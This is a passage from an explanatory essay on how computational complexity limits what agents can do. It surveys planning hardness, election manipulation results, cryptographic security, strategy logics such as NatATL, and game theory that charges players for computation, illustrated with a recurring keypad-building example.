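The puzzle game Sokoban shows the same difficulty. The player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto storage squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) builds a Turing machine with a limited tape out of walls and boxes. The resulting puzzle has a solution if and only if the machine outputs "yes", and the longer the machine runs, the more moves the solution takes. Robert Hearn and Erik Demaine later proved that Sokoban remains PSPACE-complete even without barriers. The player sees the whole warehouse and knows all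 the rules, so the difficulty is purely computational.

### Planning without seeing the state

Planning can be hard even with a complete map if the agent can't tell where it is on the map. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for an MDP with partly hidden states is PSPACE-complete, which makes a polynomial-time method even less likely than for an NP-complete problem. An agent that can't see the state may have to base each action on everything it has seen so far, instead of on the current state alone. If it gets one of two readings at each step, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 steps.

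Some versions of the problem can be proved hard without relying on any unproved conjecture. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* states that no polynomial-time method can compute the best policy when the agent has incomplete information or when the task's description is very compact. Planning can be even harder if the task has no fixed end. According to *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, no algorithm can then determine in every case whether a good enough policy exists, however long it runs.

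Ignorance and computational difficulty are different obstacles, but ignorance can make a plan harder to compute. An agent that lacks information has to consider what might be true and what it might learn, which can take far more computation than planning with all the facts. Version one of the keypad example avoids this complication because every code looks the same to the agent.

### Counting the search for the codes

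A complete map of the keypad building would have a million rows for what the agent might enter in the lobby, and sixteen of these rows would lead into a room. Anyone with the map could look up the codes, but in version two, whoever drew it would first have had to factor the labels. If we measured difficulty against the size of the map, we would leave out the factoring, which is the work we wanted to measure. The input should instead be the label and the rule that the label's six-digit prime factor is the code, because that is what the agent has.

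| Search for the code to room 7 | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Version one, entering codes at ten seconds each, if the building allowed repeated attempts | 1,000,000 | 116 days |
| Version two, person with a list of primes, one division a minute | 68,906 | 48 days |
| Version two, person without a list, trying every number that ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 360,000 | 250 days |
| Version two, computer doing a million divisions a second | 68,906 | 0.07 seconds |

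In version one, the agent can test a code only by entering it, and it gets only one attempt. In version two, it can test candidates on paper first, so its speed at arithmetic determines whether it gets in.

Each of these counts applies to one method, so it gives only an upper limit on the difficulty. A list of primes saves the person about 200 days, and Pollard's rho method, published in 1975, could save more. It typically finds a six-digit factor in about a thousand steps, although each step involves longer numbers than a single trial division. To show that the code was out of reach for every method, we would need a proof that no faster method exists, and nobody has such a proof for factoring.

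### Hard in the worst case, easy in most elections

When a problem is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard, it is very unlikely that any fast method solves every instance. But an agent faces only particular instances, and most of them may be easy. Researchers have closely studied this difference between worst-case and typical difficulty in voting, where the plan is a single ballot.

In the 1970s, Gibbard and Satterthwaite each proved that if at least three candidates can win, every voting rule except a dictatorship sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that elections might be safe anyway, because a voter may be unable to work out which false ballot to cast. They assumed that this voter knows how everyone else will vote, so only computational difficulty can protect the election.

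Many common rules offer no protection. For example, under plurality voting or the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, a simple procedure finds a ballot that elects the voter's chosen candidate, if such a ballot exists. The voter ranks that candidate first, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can go there without preventing the win.

The procedure fails for a rule called second-order Copeland. Each candidate's score is the number of rivals they would beat head to head, and ties go to the candidate whose beaten rivals have the highest total score. Chess federations break tournament ties similarly. Under this rule, helping one candidate also helps everyone who beat that candidate, so the effect of a ballot is hard to predict.

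To prove that manipulation is NP-complete, Bartholdi and colleagues constructed an election in which the manipulator's candidate is level with a group of rivals. The only undecided contests are ties between separate pairs of minor candidates, and the manipulator's ballot decides each one. Each rival has beaten three minor candidates and will draw level on the tie-break if all three win. The manipulator therefore needs a single ballot that, for every rival, makes at least one of those three lose. Fifty pairs give about a million billion possible combinations of results. Choosing one that works is as hard as satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of setting yes-or-no variables so that every condition on a list holds.

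Bartholdi and colleagues admitted that this theorem shows only that some elections are hard to manipulate. Real elections might be small, or have enough structure to make manipulation easy, and good rules of thumb for manipulating them might exist. With five candidates, the manipulator can try all 120 possible rankings. Bartholdi and colleagues said that only experiments could settle how much these possibilities matter.

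In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) ran experiments on single transferable vote (STV), a rule that Ireland uses to elect its president. STV eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, transfers those ballots to their next choices, and repeats until someone has a majority. Manipulating STV is NP-hard if there is no limit on the number of candidates. Walsh generated 1,000 elections for each combination of settings, with up to 128 candidates and 128 voters. His program had to find a ballot that would elect a randomly chosen candidate or prove that no such ballot existed.

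The best upper bound on an earlier algorithm's work grows by a factor of 1.62 with each extra candidate and exceeds 10²⁶ for 128 candidates. With random votes and a fixed number of voters, Walsh found a factor of about 1.008. The work grew faster when he increased voters and candidates together, by roughly 8% per candidate between 64 and 128. The largest of these elections took about three minutes on average on a desktop computer, compared with nearly two hours for the earlier algorithm. The better program therefore made these elections feasible within a ten-minute limit, although the problem stayed in the same complexity class.

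Walsh got similar results with real votes, including ten teams of scientists' rankings of 32 trajectories for a NASA spacecraft. He had to reuse the same few votes to build larger elections, so these results are weaker evidence about large electorates. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) conjectures that manipulation by one voter may be easy in any STV election with no more than a hundred voters and candidates.

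But "easy" here includes cases in which the program quickly proved that no ballot would work. One ballot rarely changes the result when there are many voters, and finding out quickly that it can't gives a voter no extra power. Walsh had also found some hard elections in an earlier study of the veto rule, under which each voter rejects one candidate. In those elections, the votes had different weights, were highly correlated and left the result finely balanced. A single voter who voted independently of the others was enough to make them easy.

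In *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) tried to explain why nobody had managed to design a voting rule that resists manipulation in most cases. Their procedure starts with any ballot and records the winner, A. It then puts each other candidate first on the ballot in turn, with A last, until the winner changes. With five candidates, it runs the voting rule at most five times.

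The procedure finds every possible winner if the manipulators can make either of exactly two candidates win and the voting rule is weakly monotonic. Weak monotonicity means that if the manipulators can make a candidate win, then ranking that candidate first and A last stops A from winning. The procedure therefore succeeds at least as often as both conditions hold. To measure how often they do, Conitzer and Sandholm drew 1,000 manipulable elections for each setting. With three candidates, one manipulator and votes scattered around a shared ranking, the proportion that met both conditions approached 100% for all the common rules as the number of voters grew. With random votes, it still rose above 70%.

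They point out that a strange voting rule could easily make manipulation hard in every case. For example, the rule could count a ballot only if part of it contained the solution to a hard factoring problem, which would be like version two of the keypad example. They don't recommend such a rule.

Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, review several other results that support the same conclusion. For many rules, a coalition much smaller than the square root of the number of voters (100 in an election with 10,000 voters) almost never has a way to change the result, while a much larger one almost always has an easy way. Other theorems show that under any reasonable rule, a randomly chosen false ballot helps often enough that a manipulator can find one that works by testing random ballots on paper. But these theorems assume that every ranking is equally likely, and real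 votes have much more structure. Faliszewski and Procaccia therefore considered it unsettled whether any reasonable rule is usually hard to manipulate, although all the work up to then suggested that none is.

### Problems that people make hard on purpose

Unlike the voting problem, some NP problems are hard in typical cases. Bartholdi and colleagues compared their aim with that of cryptography, which is to make a message easy for its intended reader to decode and hard for everyone else. A cipher that was hard to break only in rare cases would be useless, because each user generates a key at random and needs that particular key to be safe. Cryptographers therefore look for problems whose typical instances are hard, such as factoring the product of two large random primes.

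Cryptographers also measure security by the amount of work an attack takes. If a cipher has 128 bits of security, the best known attack takes about 2 to the power 128 steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need around ten trillion years to complete it. A more detailed statement gives an upper limit on the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of steps. A statement of what is feasible for a given agent, budget and reliability has the same form.

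By this standard, the label on room 7 has about 16 bits of security against trial division, since 2 to the power 16 is 65,536. The keys that protect bank accounts can use the same mathematical problem as the labels, but with numbers so much larger that solving it goes from trivial for a laptop to infeasible.

Such figures are based on the best published attack. Bartholdi and colleagues thought that proving a problem dependably hard was beyond the complexity theory of their time, and nobody has since proved that factoring is hard. If someone finds a faster method, every agent that learns it will be able to do more, even if nothing else changes.

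### Whether complexity limits powerful agents

Some writers have argued that computational complexity will prevent AI from becoming very powerful, but *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, challenges nearly every step of this argument. The technologist Ramez Naam, for example, suggested that designing more intelligent minds probably gets disproportionately harder at each level of intelligence, as many problems do when they grow. If so, a more capable AI would solve only slightly larger problems than people can, and would gain only slightly more from solving them.

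Branwen first points out that agents rarely need a perfect answer to the worst possible instance. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities and is NP-hard, yet researchers have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Planning is often manageable too. He quotes a 2012 paper by Rintanen, whose program translates planning problems into satisfiability problems. Excluding the translation, it solved a problem with 989,250 actions and 5,185 state variables in 14.5 seconds. If each variable is a yes-or-no fact, a table with one row per state would have more than 10^1500 rows.

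Agents can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at navigating, but its owners can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. And small advantages can add up. By Branwen's calculation, the chess program Komodo would have won about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. These figures are approximate because his rating formula counts a draw as half a win. He concludes that complexity classes offer little guidance about what people or AIs can do. Anyone deriving a limit on their abilities from computation would have to work out how the performance of actual algorithms affects success over a range of tasks, and what further resources that success would bring.

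Branwen is right that a complexity class can't establish how powerful an agent is, but his ways around difficulty don't work for every goal. A delivery route can be 0.05% too long and still be fine, but a door code has to be exactly right. Advantages add up over many games or many days of trading, but not when an agent gets only one attempt. Naam is also right that, for some tasks, a much faster agent can solve only slightly larger problems. An agent that is a thousand times faster can handle only about three more digits by trial division, or ten more lights if it has to go through every state.

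Branwen would reply that a capable agent doesn't have to solve the problem as stated. He lists ways the US National Security Agency gets at encrypted information without any mathematical breakthrough, such as intercepting computers in the post and stealing keys. Similarly, an agent in the keypad building might take the door off its hinges or persuade the caretaker to help. But the description of the world should include these extra actions from the start. Leaving them out makes the search look harder than it is.

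A commenter on *Complexity no Bar to AI* at LessWrong objected more modestly that complexity is still decent evidence of difficulty, especially if you consider the average case and allow approximate answers. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Branwen, claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human abilities. That claim is too strong, because growth rates have practical consequences. If the people who label the doors replace the six-digit primes with twelve-digit ones, they do only a little more multiplication, but the number of candidates grows by a factor of nearly half a million. A laptop that does a million trial divisions a second then needs more than nine hours instead of a fraction of a second, and a person with a pencil needs over 60,000 years.

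## Counting only strategies of limited complexity

Empowerment and POWER credit an agent with the best of all possible policies. The most direct way to allow for its limits is to remove the policies that are too complicated for it and take the best of the rest:

Limited value(s) = max over policies π of complexity at most k of V^π(s)

Here V^π(s) is the value of policy π from state s. Replacing the optimal value with the limited value when averaging over goals gives a limited version of POWER. In a deterministic world, a limited version of empowerment counts only the states that policies within the complexity limit can reach. The formula doesn't specify how to measure a policy's complexity. Logicians have mostly used either the length of the policy's description or the running time of a program that carries it out.

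### Strategies short enough to follow

Logicians who study interacting agents often express their abilities in alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL. Its formulas combine words about time, such as "next", "eventually" and "always", with a symbol for who can make something happen. For example, ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩ F ticket means that the customer has a strategy that eventually produces a ticket, whatever everyone else does. The symbol can also name a coalition, which is a group of agents that act together. Ability in ATL therefore means being able to guarantee a result, even if others make mistakes or act maliciously.

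ATL puts no limit on how complicated a strategy may be, so a formula saying that a customer can get a ticket from a machine can be true even if every working strategy has millions of entries. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano object in *Natural Strategic Ability* that such a machine would be useless in practice, because nobody could follow the strategy. Their logic, NatATL, therefore adds a limit on the strategy's size to the formula. ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩≤10 F ticket means that the customer has a strategy of size at most 10 that eventually gets them a ticket.

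A strategy in NatATL is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. The last condition is always true, so the agent always has a rule to follow. The size of the strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions. Each fact, "not", "and" or "or" counts as one symbol, and so does the always-true condition. Brackets and actions don't count.

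For example, a badly programmed ticket machine goes wrong if the customer pays too early or cancels after paying. One strategy that works is:

- if there is no ticket, no selection, no payment and no error, select a ticket;
- if the selection is finished, pay;
- otherwise wait.

The first condition has four facts, four "nots" and three "ands", which makes 11 symbols, and the other two have one each. The total is 13, but a different order does the same job with 5:

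- if you have paid, wait;
- if you have a ticket, wait;
- if there is an error, wait;
- if the selection is finished, pay;
- otherwise select a ticket.

No smaller strategy works, so the customer can get a ticket with a limit of 5 but not with a limit of 4. Jamroga and his co-authors also consider counting only the different facts in a strategy, or only its longest condition. They prefer the total, partly because psychologists have found that how difficult people judge a concept to be often matches the length of the shortest formula for it. That supports the total as a measure of how hard a rule is to understand, but not of how hard it is to invent.

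The conditions can also represent ignorance. In another of their examples, a robber enters a bank while the bank sets a switch to 0 or 1. Inside, the robber must try the matching number, and the wrong one sets off the alarm. Once the bank has set the switch, either "always try 0" or "always try 1" is sure to work, and both strategies have size 1. But before the robber goes in, no strategy of any size is sure to work, because the only fact a condition could use is "inside", which is true whether the switch is set to 0 or 1.

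Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2019) later extended this work to agents that can't tell some situations apart. In *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information*, they found that such uncertainty usually doesn't make abilities harder to verify. This is unusual, since hidden information makes many planning problems much harder.

### Limits on memory, and allowances for chance and energy

A strategy may also need memory. A cleaning robot that has to visit two rooms in turn from the same corridor must remember which one it visited last. Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, represents such a strategy as a machine with a fixed number of memory states. At each step the machine looks at the current situation, chooses an action and updates its memory. A machine with one memory state has no memory, and the cleaning robot needs two states. When players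 can't see everything and may remember everything, no algorithm can decide in every case what the players can achieve. Limiting them to k memory states makes the question decidable, and no harder than for players without memory. Requiring only that the memory be finite leaves it undecidable in games with three or more players.

A strategy can be simple by one way of counting but not by the other. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the machine for a strategy may be exponentially larger than its list of rules. Anyone who limits complexity therefore has to choose a language for describing strategies, and the choice can change what the agent counts as able to do.

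Berthon and his co-authors also add probability to the logic. Their formulas state that a coalition has a strategy of size at most k that reaches its goal with at least a given probability. For instance, a voter might need a simple strategy that gives her a 90% chance of checking the signature on her vote. In another example, a robot wanders at random through a maze while a coalition opens and closes some of the doors. The coalition can ensure that the robot eventually reaches one target, but can give it only a one-half chance of reaching the other, because opponents control a door that can trap it on the way. These formulas resemble statements about what a given agent can feasibly do with a given budget and reliability, except that the budget limits the size of the strategy and not the effort of finding it.

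A short strategy can also take a very long time to carry out. The row of 20 lights that count upwards in binary needs 1,048,575 presses, but a strategy of size 41 is enough: "if light 1 is not on, press switch 1; if light 2 is not on, press switch 2", and so on to light 20, then "otherwise wait".

To exclude such strategies, *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent a limited supply of resources that its actions use up and that it can't refill. In one example, a drone carries a valuable object to a rescue zone while avoiding a pursuer. Moving right uses 3 units of battery and ascending uses 2, so a drone with 5 units can do each once. The limit applies only to the drone's actions, not to the computation needed to plan its route. Agents can also partly achieve their goals, on a scale from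 0 to 1.

### Six keystrokes in the keypad building

In the keypad example, suppose we measure a strategy by its number of keystrokes. Every code has six digits, and the open doors on the left need no keystrokes.

| Strategies counted | Left side, either version | Right side, version one | Right side, version two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five keystrokes | 2 bits, POWER 0.80 | 0 bits, POWER 0.50 | 0 bits, POWER 0.50 |
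| Up to six keystrokes | 2 bits, POWER 0.80 | 4.09 bits, POWER 0.94 | 4.09 bits, POWER 0.94 |

With a limit of five, the laptop in version two gets no credit for rooms it could open in less than a second. With a limit of six, every agent gets credit for all sixteen rooms, including the person with the pencil and the agent in version one that cannot learn the codes. No limit in between would separate the agents.

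NatATL's way of counting doesn't solve the problem. If entering a whole code is one action, "always enter 104,729" has size 1, and so does the same strategy with any other code. We can fix version one by treating it like the robber's switch and having someone set the codes after the agent has chosen its strategy. Then no strategy of any size guarantees a room, and the probabilistic version of the logic gives the correct chance of one in a million for room 7. This fix doesn't work for version two, because the agent can see the label, which determines the code.

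Memory limits have the same weakness. A machine with six memory states is far too small to divide a thirteen-digit number, but it can press six particular keys in order. One such machine presses the right keys for room 7, so the agent gets credit for the room under a six-state limit. The work of factoring the label goes into choosing that machine, and the limit doesn't count that work.

A strategy can thus be short to state but hard to find, or long to state but easy to find. If a caretaker chalked a sixty-digit code on a door, the agent could copy it, but a limit of six keystrokes would still exclude the room. Jamroga and colleagues explain that their limits concern how sophisticated a strategy is, not how hard it is to produce.

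Length puts an upper limit on the search. There are only a million six-digit sequences, so an agent that could test each one would eventually find the code. But each extra digit multiplies the number of sequences by ten, and the number of possible rule lists also grows exponentially with their size.

Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, identify this search as the main practical obstacle to using NatATL. Checking a given strategy takes comparatively little computation, but an existing tool that searches exhaustively for strategies took about 0.8 seconds on a game with 6 states and 312.5 seconds on one with 12, and it timed out at 14. They instead had a language model, Qwen3-32B, propose strategies and a separate program check them, which took about 200 seconds on a game with 50 states, 11 cooperating agents and a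 size limit of 100.

They report 92% accuracy on 1,411 test problems. In 41 of the failures the model proposed a strategy that didn't work, and in 72 it found none although some strategy existed. However, they checked whether a strategy existed without applying the size limit, so some of those 72 problems may have had no solution within it. The comparison with the older tool is also uneven, because the tool searches exhaustively and can therefore prove that no strategy works, which a language model can't do. Still, the experiment distinguishes whether a short strategy exists from whether a particular system finds it, which NatATL's formulas don't.

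### One program for a whole family of games

We can stop the agent from getting the code without computing it by requiring a single strategy that works for every possible label. A list with a separate rule for each label would then need about 40 billion entries, one for each product of a six-digit and a seven-digit prime. But a trial division program handles every label in a few lines. The program is hard to use because it takes so long to run, so the limit should apply to running time.

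Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, define ability in this way. They want to avoid arbitrary limits, and ask why a coffee recipe of 10 symbols should be acceptable if one of 11 is too complex. They therefore use complexity classes, which require a family of games of increasing size. A strategy is then a Turing machine that receives a full description of the game and everything the agent has observed so far, and always stops and outputs the agent's next action.

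An agent has uniform ability within a complexity class, such as polynomial time, if one program guarantees the agent's goal in every game of the family and always computes the next action within a time limit of that class. Each member of a coalition has its own program. "Uniform" here means that the same program is used for all the games. In the definition of constructive knowledge, a uniform strategy is instead one that prescribes the same action in situations the agent can't tell apart.

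The running example is a machine that makes n cups of coffee. First Alice and then Bob press "request sugar" or "skip" several times. The machine counts the requests and takes the corresponding term of the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the two before it). It writes the number in binary, and each digit determines whether one of the cups gets sugar. Bob gets the last cup, which is sweet if the number is odd. He also makes the last choice, which lets him choose between two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers. At least one of any two neighbours is odd, so Bob can always get sugar.

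How long Bob needs depends on his program. A simple one that calculates every Fibonacci number from scratch takes exponential time, while one that stores its intermediate results takes time proportional to n. Because every third Fibonacci number is even, he could do even better by checking whether the number of requests so far is divisible by three. By Dima and Jamroga's definition, Bob has polynomial-time ability because a fast program exists, even if the slow program is the only one he knows.

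Dima and Jamroga say that the agent doesn't have to be able to verify that its program wins or stays within the time limit. They compare this to the distinction between objective and subjective ability. Lizzie has objective ability because she can press the winning button, even though she doesn't know which one it is. Likewise, if an undiscovered polynomial-time method for factoring exists, every agent already has the objective ability to factor in polynomial time.

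### The satisfiability game

More computing time does give an agent more abilities, at least if P differs from NP. To prove this, Dima and Jamroga turn the satisfiability problem into a game between a verifier and a refuter. Suppose that someone is planning a dinner and has to satisfy two conditions:

- Ann comes or Ben stays away.
- Ann stays away or Cal comes.

The game goes as follows:

1. The refuter secretly picks one of the conditions.
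2. The verifier goes through the guests in a fixed order and declares whether each one comes. She can see which guest is next, but not which condition the refuter picked.
3. If a declaration makes the chosen condition true, the verifier wins at once.
4. If she reaches the end of the guest list without making it true, she loses.

Suppose the verifier declares that Ann and Ben come and Cal stays away. She wins if the refuter picked the first condition, but loses if he picked the second. If she declares that Ann and Cal come, she wins in either case, whatever she says about Ben.

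The verifier can't see the refuter's choice, so she has to make the same declarations for every condition. She learns only that she hasn't won yet, which is the same whichever condition is in play. Her strategy is therefore a guest list. It guarantees a win exactly when it satisfies all the conditions together, so finding a winning strategy is the satisfiability problem.

Dima and Jamroga consider the family of all such games in which at least one guest list satisfies every condition. The verifier can win all of them in exponential time by checking the possible lists one by one until she finds one that works.

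Suppose she also had a polynomial-time program that won every game in the family. Anyone could use it to solve the satisfiability problem. Given a new set of conditions, they would build the game and run the program once against each condition the refuter might pick. Each run lasts only a couple of steps longer than the guest list. If the program wins every run, its declarations satisfy all the conditions. If it loses any run, no list satisfies them all, because otherwise the program would have won.

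The whole test takes polynomial time, but satisfiability is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time test for it would mean that P equals NP. If P and NP differ, the verifier has exponential-time ability in this family but not polynomial-time ability.

### A fresh program for every game

We may underestimate an attacker if we require one program for all games. Dima and Jamroga describe an attacker who prepares a new method each time the defenders lengthen their keys. They therefore define a second kind of ability, called adaptive ability, which allows a different program for each game in the family. Each program must still be fast relative to the size of its game.

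Uniform ability implies adaptive ability, since an agent can use the same program every time. The satisfiability game shows that the reverse doesn't hold if P differs from NP. Each game has at least one guest list that works, so for each game there is a program that contains such a list and reads out the next declaration. It runs fast because it only has to track its place in the list. The verifier therefore has adaptive polynomial-time ability in every game, even those where finding the list would take impractically long.

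The search for a guest list now happens while someone is writing the program, and the definition doesn't count that time, so this isn't a fast solution to the satisfiability problem. Dima and Jamroga mention that their attacker needs time to prepare each new method, but adaptive ability doesn't depend on how long the preparation takes.

The two definitions also differ in the keypad building if we imagine a family of buildings with longer and longer primes. Here the program must receive only the labels, which departs from the original definition. A full description of the game would include what happens after each possible entry, so the program could look up the correct code without factoring anything. (In the satisfiability game, the full description doesn't reveal the answer, because the program must still find one guest list that meets every condition the refuter might have picked.) When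 the program receives only the labels, the results for opening room 7 in version two are as follows.

| Kind of ability | Does the agent have it in version two? |
|---|---|
| Uniform, exponential time | Yes, by trial division |
| Uniform, polynomial time | Only if a polynomial-time method exists for factoring such labels |
| Adaptive, polynomial time | Yes, with each code written into its own program |

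Uniform ability shows that factoring is the obstacle, which a limit on keystrokes can't do. But it gives the same answers for the laptop and the person with the pencil, so we can't use it to determine which of them will open room 7 within an hour.

### Abilities that no algorithm can determine

Using these definitions in a measure requires determining which abilities an agent has. Dima and Jamroga prove that no algorithm can do this in every case, even for a single agent with only one possible action. They start with any Turing machine and build a series of games, each replaying a longer initial part of the machine's run. The agent can only stay idle, and its goal is for the machine never to stop. It can guarantee this in every game exactly when the machine runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether a machine will eventually stop, so none can always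 tell whether the agent has this ability.

The difficulty in that proof comes entirely from the family of games, since the strategy "stay idle" couldn't be simpler. But the problem can also be undecidable for a single game if two agents who observe different things have to cooperate, even when their programs must run in polynomial time.

The question is decidable for one agent in one finite game with any time limit that grows at least in proportion to the length of the agent's history. If any strategy wins, some program carries it out within the limit. The program may be enormous, but its size counts as a constant because the game is fixed. So in a single keypad building, such a limit doesn't change whether the agent can win. Dima and Jamroga don't consider their decidable cases very exciting, but hope they will be a starting point for more interesting ones.

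### Recipes for users and limits on attackers

Limiting complexity works well when someone else supplies the strategy. A railway company can print the five rules on its ticket machine, so customers only have to follow them. Jamroga and colleagues suggest a similar test for vote buying, where a voter and a buyer need a joint strategy that gets the voter paid for voting as agreed. If the simplest such strategy has a size above 50, most voters may be unable to follow it or unwilling to trust the buyer to follow it. The test assumes that the buyer can explain the strategy, so the difficulty of inventing it matters less.

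They also suggest, less convincingly, that designers define a game's level as the size of its smallest winning strategy. A puzzle that a player solves by typing one obscure word would then be at the lowest level, even if hardly anyone could finish it.

Security engineers have a different reason to use such limits. They would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one. If no polynomial-time program breaks a system, no attacker restricted to such programs can break it, however cleverly or luckily they choose one. Adaptive ability is a more cautious measure still, because it covers an attacker who has bought a method that took someone else years to develop. But it can be too cautious. If each game has its own fixed password, a program containing that password counts as an attack, so no system looks safe.

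The same overestimate is a problem when the aim is to measure what an agent would achieve by itself. The limit shortens the list of strategies, but the score is still that of the best one on the list, and it ignores the work of finding that strategy. A low score is informative, because an agent restricted to the list can't do better than its best strategy. A high score may only mean that the right strategy is on the list, even if the agent can't tell it apart from 999,999 others.

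## Charging the agent for its computation

Instead of removing complicated strategies, we can leave them all available and make the agent pay for the computation they take. The agent's power is then what it can gain after paying:

Net value(s) = max over programs M of the average of [reward M obtains from s − cost of running M]

The maximum is over programs, not policies, because two programs can carry out the same policy using very different amounts of computation. In Dima and Jamroga's coffee example, Bob's fast and slow programs press the same buttons. Charging for computation also avoids a sharp cut-off between strategies that count and strategies that don't, since an agent may run a program that needs a lot of computation if the reward is large enough.

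### A prize for recognising primes

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, build a theory of games on this idea. Each player chooses a Turing machine, which reads the player's private information and makes the move. Payoffs depend on the moves and on the machines' complexity, which can mean running time, memory or program length.

Their first example has one player, who receives a random odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining earns $1. If computation is free, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. If computation costs something, the player should work it out only when doing so costs less than the extra dollar.

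They then set the number's length at 31 digits and charge $2 for any program that takes two or more units of time. Faster programs are free. Giving a fixed answer takes one unit, while any real test takes more than two. A player who tests the number earns $2 and pays $2, for a net of zero. Always answering "composite" is free, but about one odd number in 35 of this size is prime, so with the $1,000 penalty for a wrong answer, the player loses about $27 on average. The best program declines every time and earns $1.

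This result depends on the player choosing the program before seeing the number. For any particular number, the best program prints the correct answer immediately, so it incurs no charge and earns $2. Halpern and Pass point this out, and add that choosing this program assumes the player already knows whether the number is prime. A charge for running time doesn't stop someone from writing the answer into the program. To prevent that, the same program has to handle many possible inputs, as in Dima and Jamroga's uniform ability.

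A player might do better by using a quick test that is usually right and declining whenever the test takes too long. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) uses the same example to justify such shortcuts, but also notes that to choose the best program, an agent has to know how long each one will run on each input, and real agents usually don't.

### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

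When several agents interact, what each can gain depends on what the others do. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Every ordinary game with finitely many players and moves has one if the players can randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to choose each move with probability one third.

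Halpern and Pass show that charging for computation can remove a game's equilibrium. Suppose the charge is 1 for a program that always makes the same move and 2 for one that randomises. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well as any mixture and carries a smaller charge, so nobody randomises in equilibrium. But if both players make fixed moves, at least one of them isn't winning and would switch to the move that beats the other's, so no pair of programs is stable.

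The same thing can happen without a direct charge for randomness. Suppose that the first 10,000 steps are free and the players randomise by tossing coins. A limited number of tosses has 2, 4, 8 or some other power of two equally likely results, and no power of two is divisible by three. The players can therefore get extremely close to a probability of one third, but they can't reach it exactly without risking more than 10,000 steps.

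In that case they can still come close to an equilibrium, in the sense that neither player can gain more than a tiny amount by switching. Halpern and Pass also prove that an exact equilibrium exists if players are not charged for randomising and choose from a finite set of basic programs. Without such conditions, there may be no equilibrium, and a measure based on what each agent gets in equilibrium would then be undefined. This problem does not arise for a single agent, as in the keypad building, because it only needs the program that is best for it.

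### The factoring game

In the factoring game, Alice names a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. If computation doesn't reduce his payoff, Bob always wins, because trial division eventually factors any number. In practice, most people would bet on Alice, because she can name the product of two enormous primes.

*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) resolves this puzzle by making payoffs shrink while the players compute. After t steps, a player with discount rate δ receives only (1 − δ)^t of the original payoff. The rate can represent impatience or the speed of the player's computer. If two players are equally impatient, but one's computer does a million steps a second and the other's does a trillion, the slower player's payoff shrinks about a million times as much with each step.

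Let Alice's rate be ε and Bob's be ε^c, where c is a constant greater than 1. A player who takes far fewer steps than 1 divided by their rate keeps nearly all of the payoff, and a player who takes far more loses nearly all of it. If ε is 0.001 and c is 3, Alice loses about a tenth of her payoff in 100 steps, while Bob takes 100 million steps to lose the same fraction of his.

Alice needs roughly one step to write each binary digit, so she can afford a number with almost 1/ε digits. Bob can afford about (1/ε)^c steps, which is roughly n^c steps for a number with n digits. As computers get faster, both rates approach zero and Alice's numbers get longer. The outcome then depends on how fast the work of factoring grows:

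- If polynomial-time methods can factor nearly all the numbers that Alice could quickly generate, and c is large enough, Bob wins in every equilibrium.
- If Alice can quickly generate numbers that defeat every polynomial-time method nearly always, there is an equilibrium in which she wins. Bob stops immediately and accepts 1.

The second result follows because any program that earned Bob noticeably more than 1 would have to factor a noticeable share of Alice's numbers before his payoff became negligible. Such a program would be a fast factoring method, which contradicts the assumption. An equilibrium here is a pair of fixed programs where neither player can switch to another fixed program for a gain that persists as the rates approach zero.

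Even if factoring is hard, Bob can still win in one equilibrium, where Alice names the number 2 and Bob uses trial division. She gains nothing by naming a harder number, because his program would eventually factor that too. Fortnow and Santhanam reply that Alice moves first, so she can steer the game towards the equilibrium she prefers.

A more serious loophole is that long programs carry no penalty. If Bob can use a different program for each discount rate, he can store a table of every number Alice might name, together with its factors. Looking up a number takes him little longer than reading it, so he wins however hard factoring is. The table grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, so it would be impossible to build in practice. Fortnow and Santhanam therefore suggest limiting the size of programs as well.

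### The best program for a given machine

A deadline is an extreme kind of charge. Computation costs nothing until time runs out, and after that no result is worth anything. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give a definition that covers this case. An agent is bounded-optimal if, of all the programs its machine can run, it has the one that gets the best average result over a given range of environments:

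Best program = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E), among those that machine M can run

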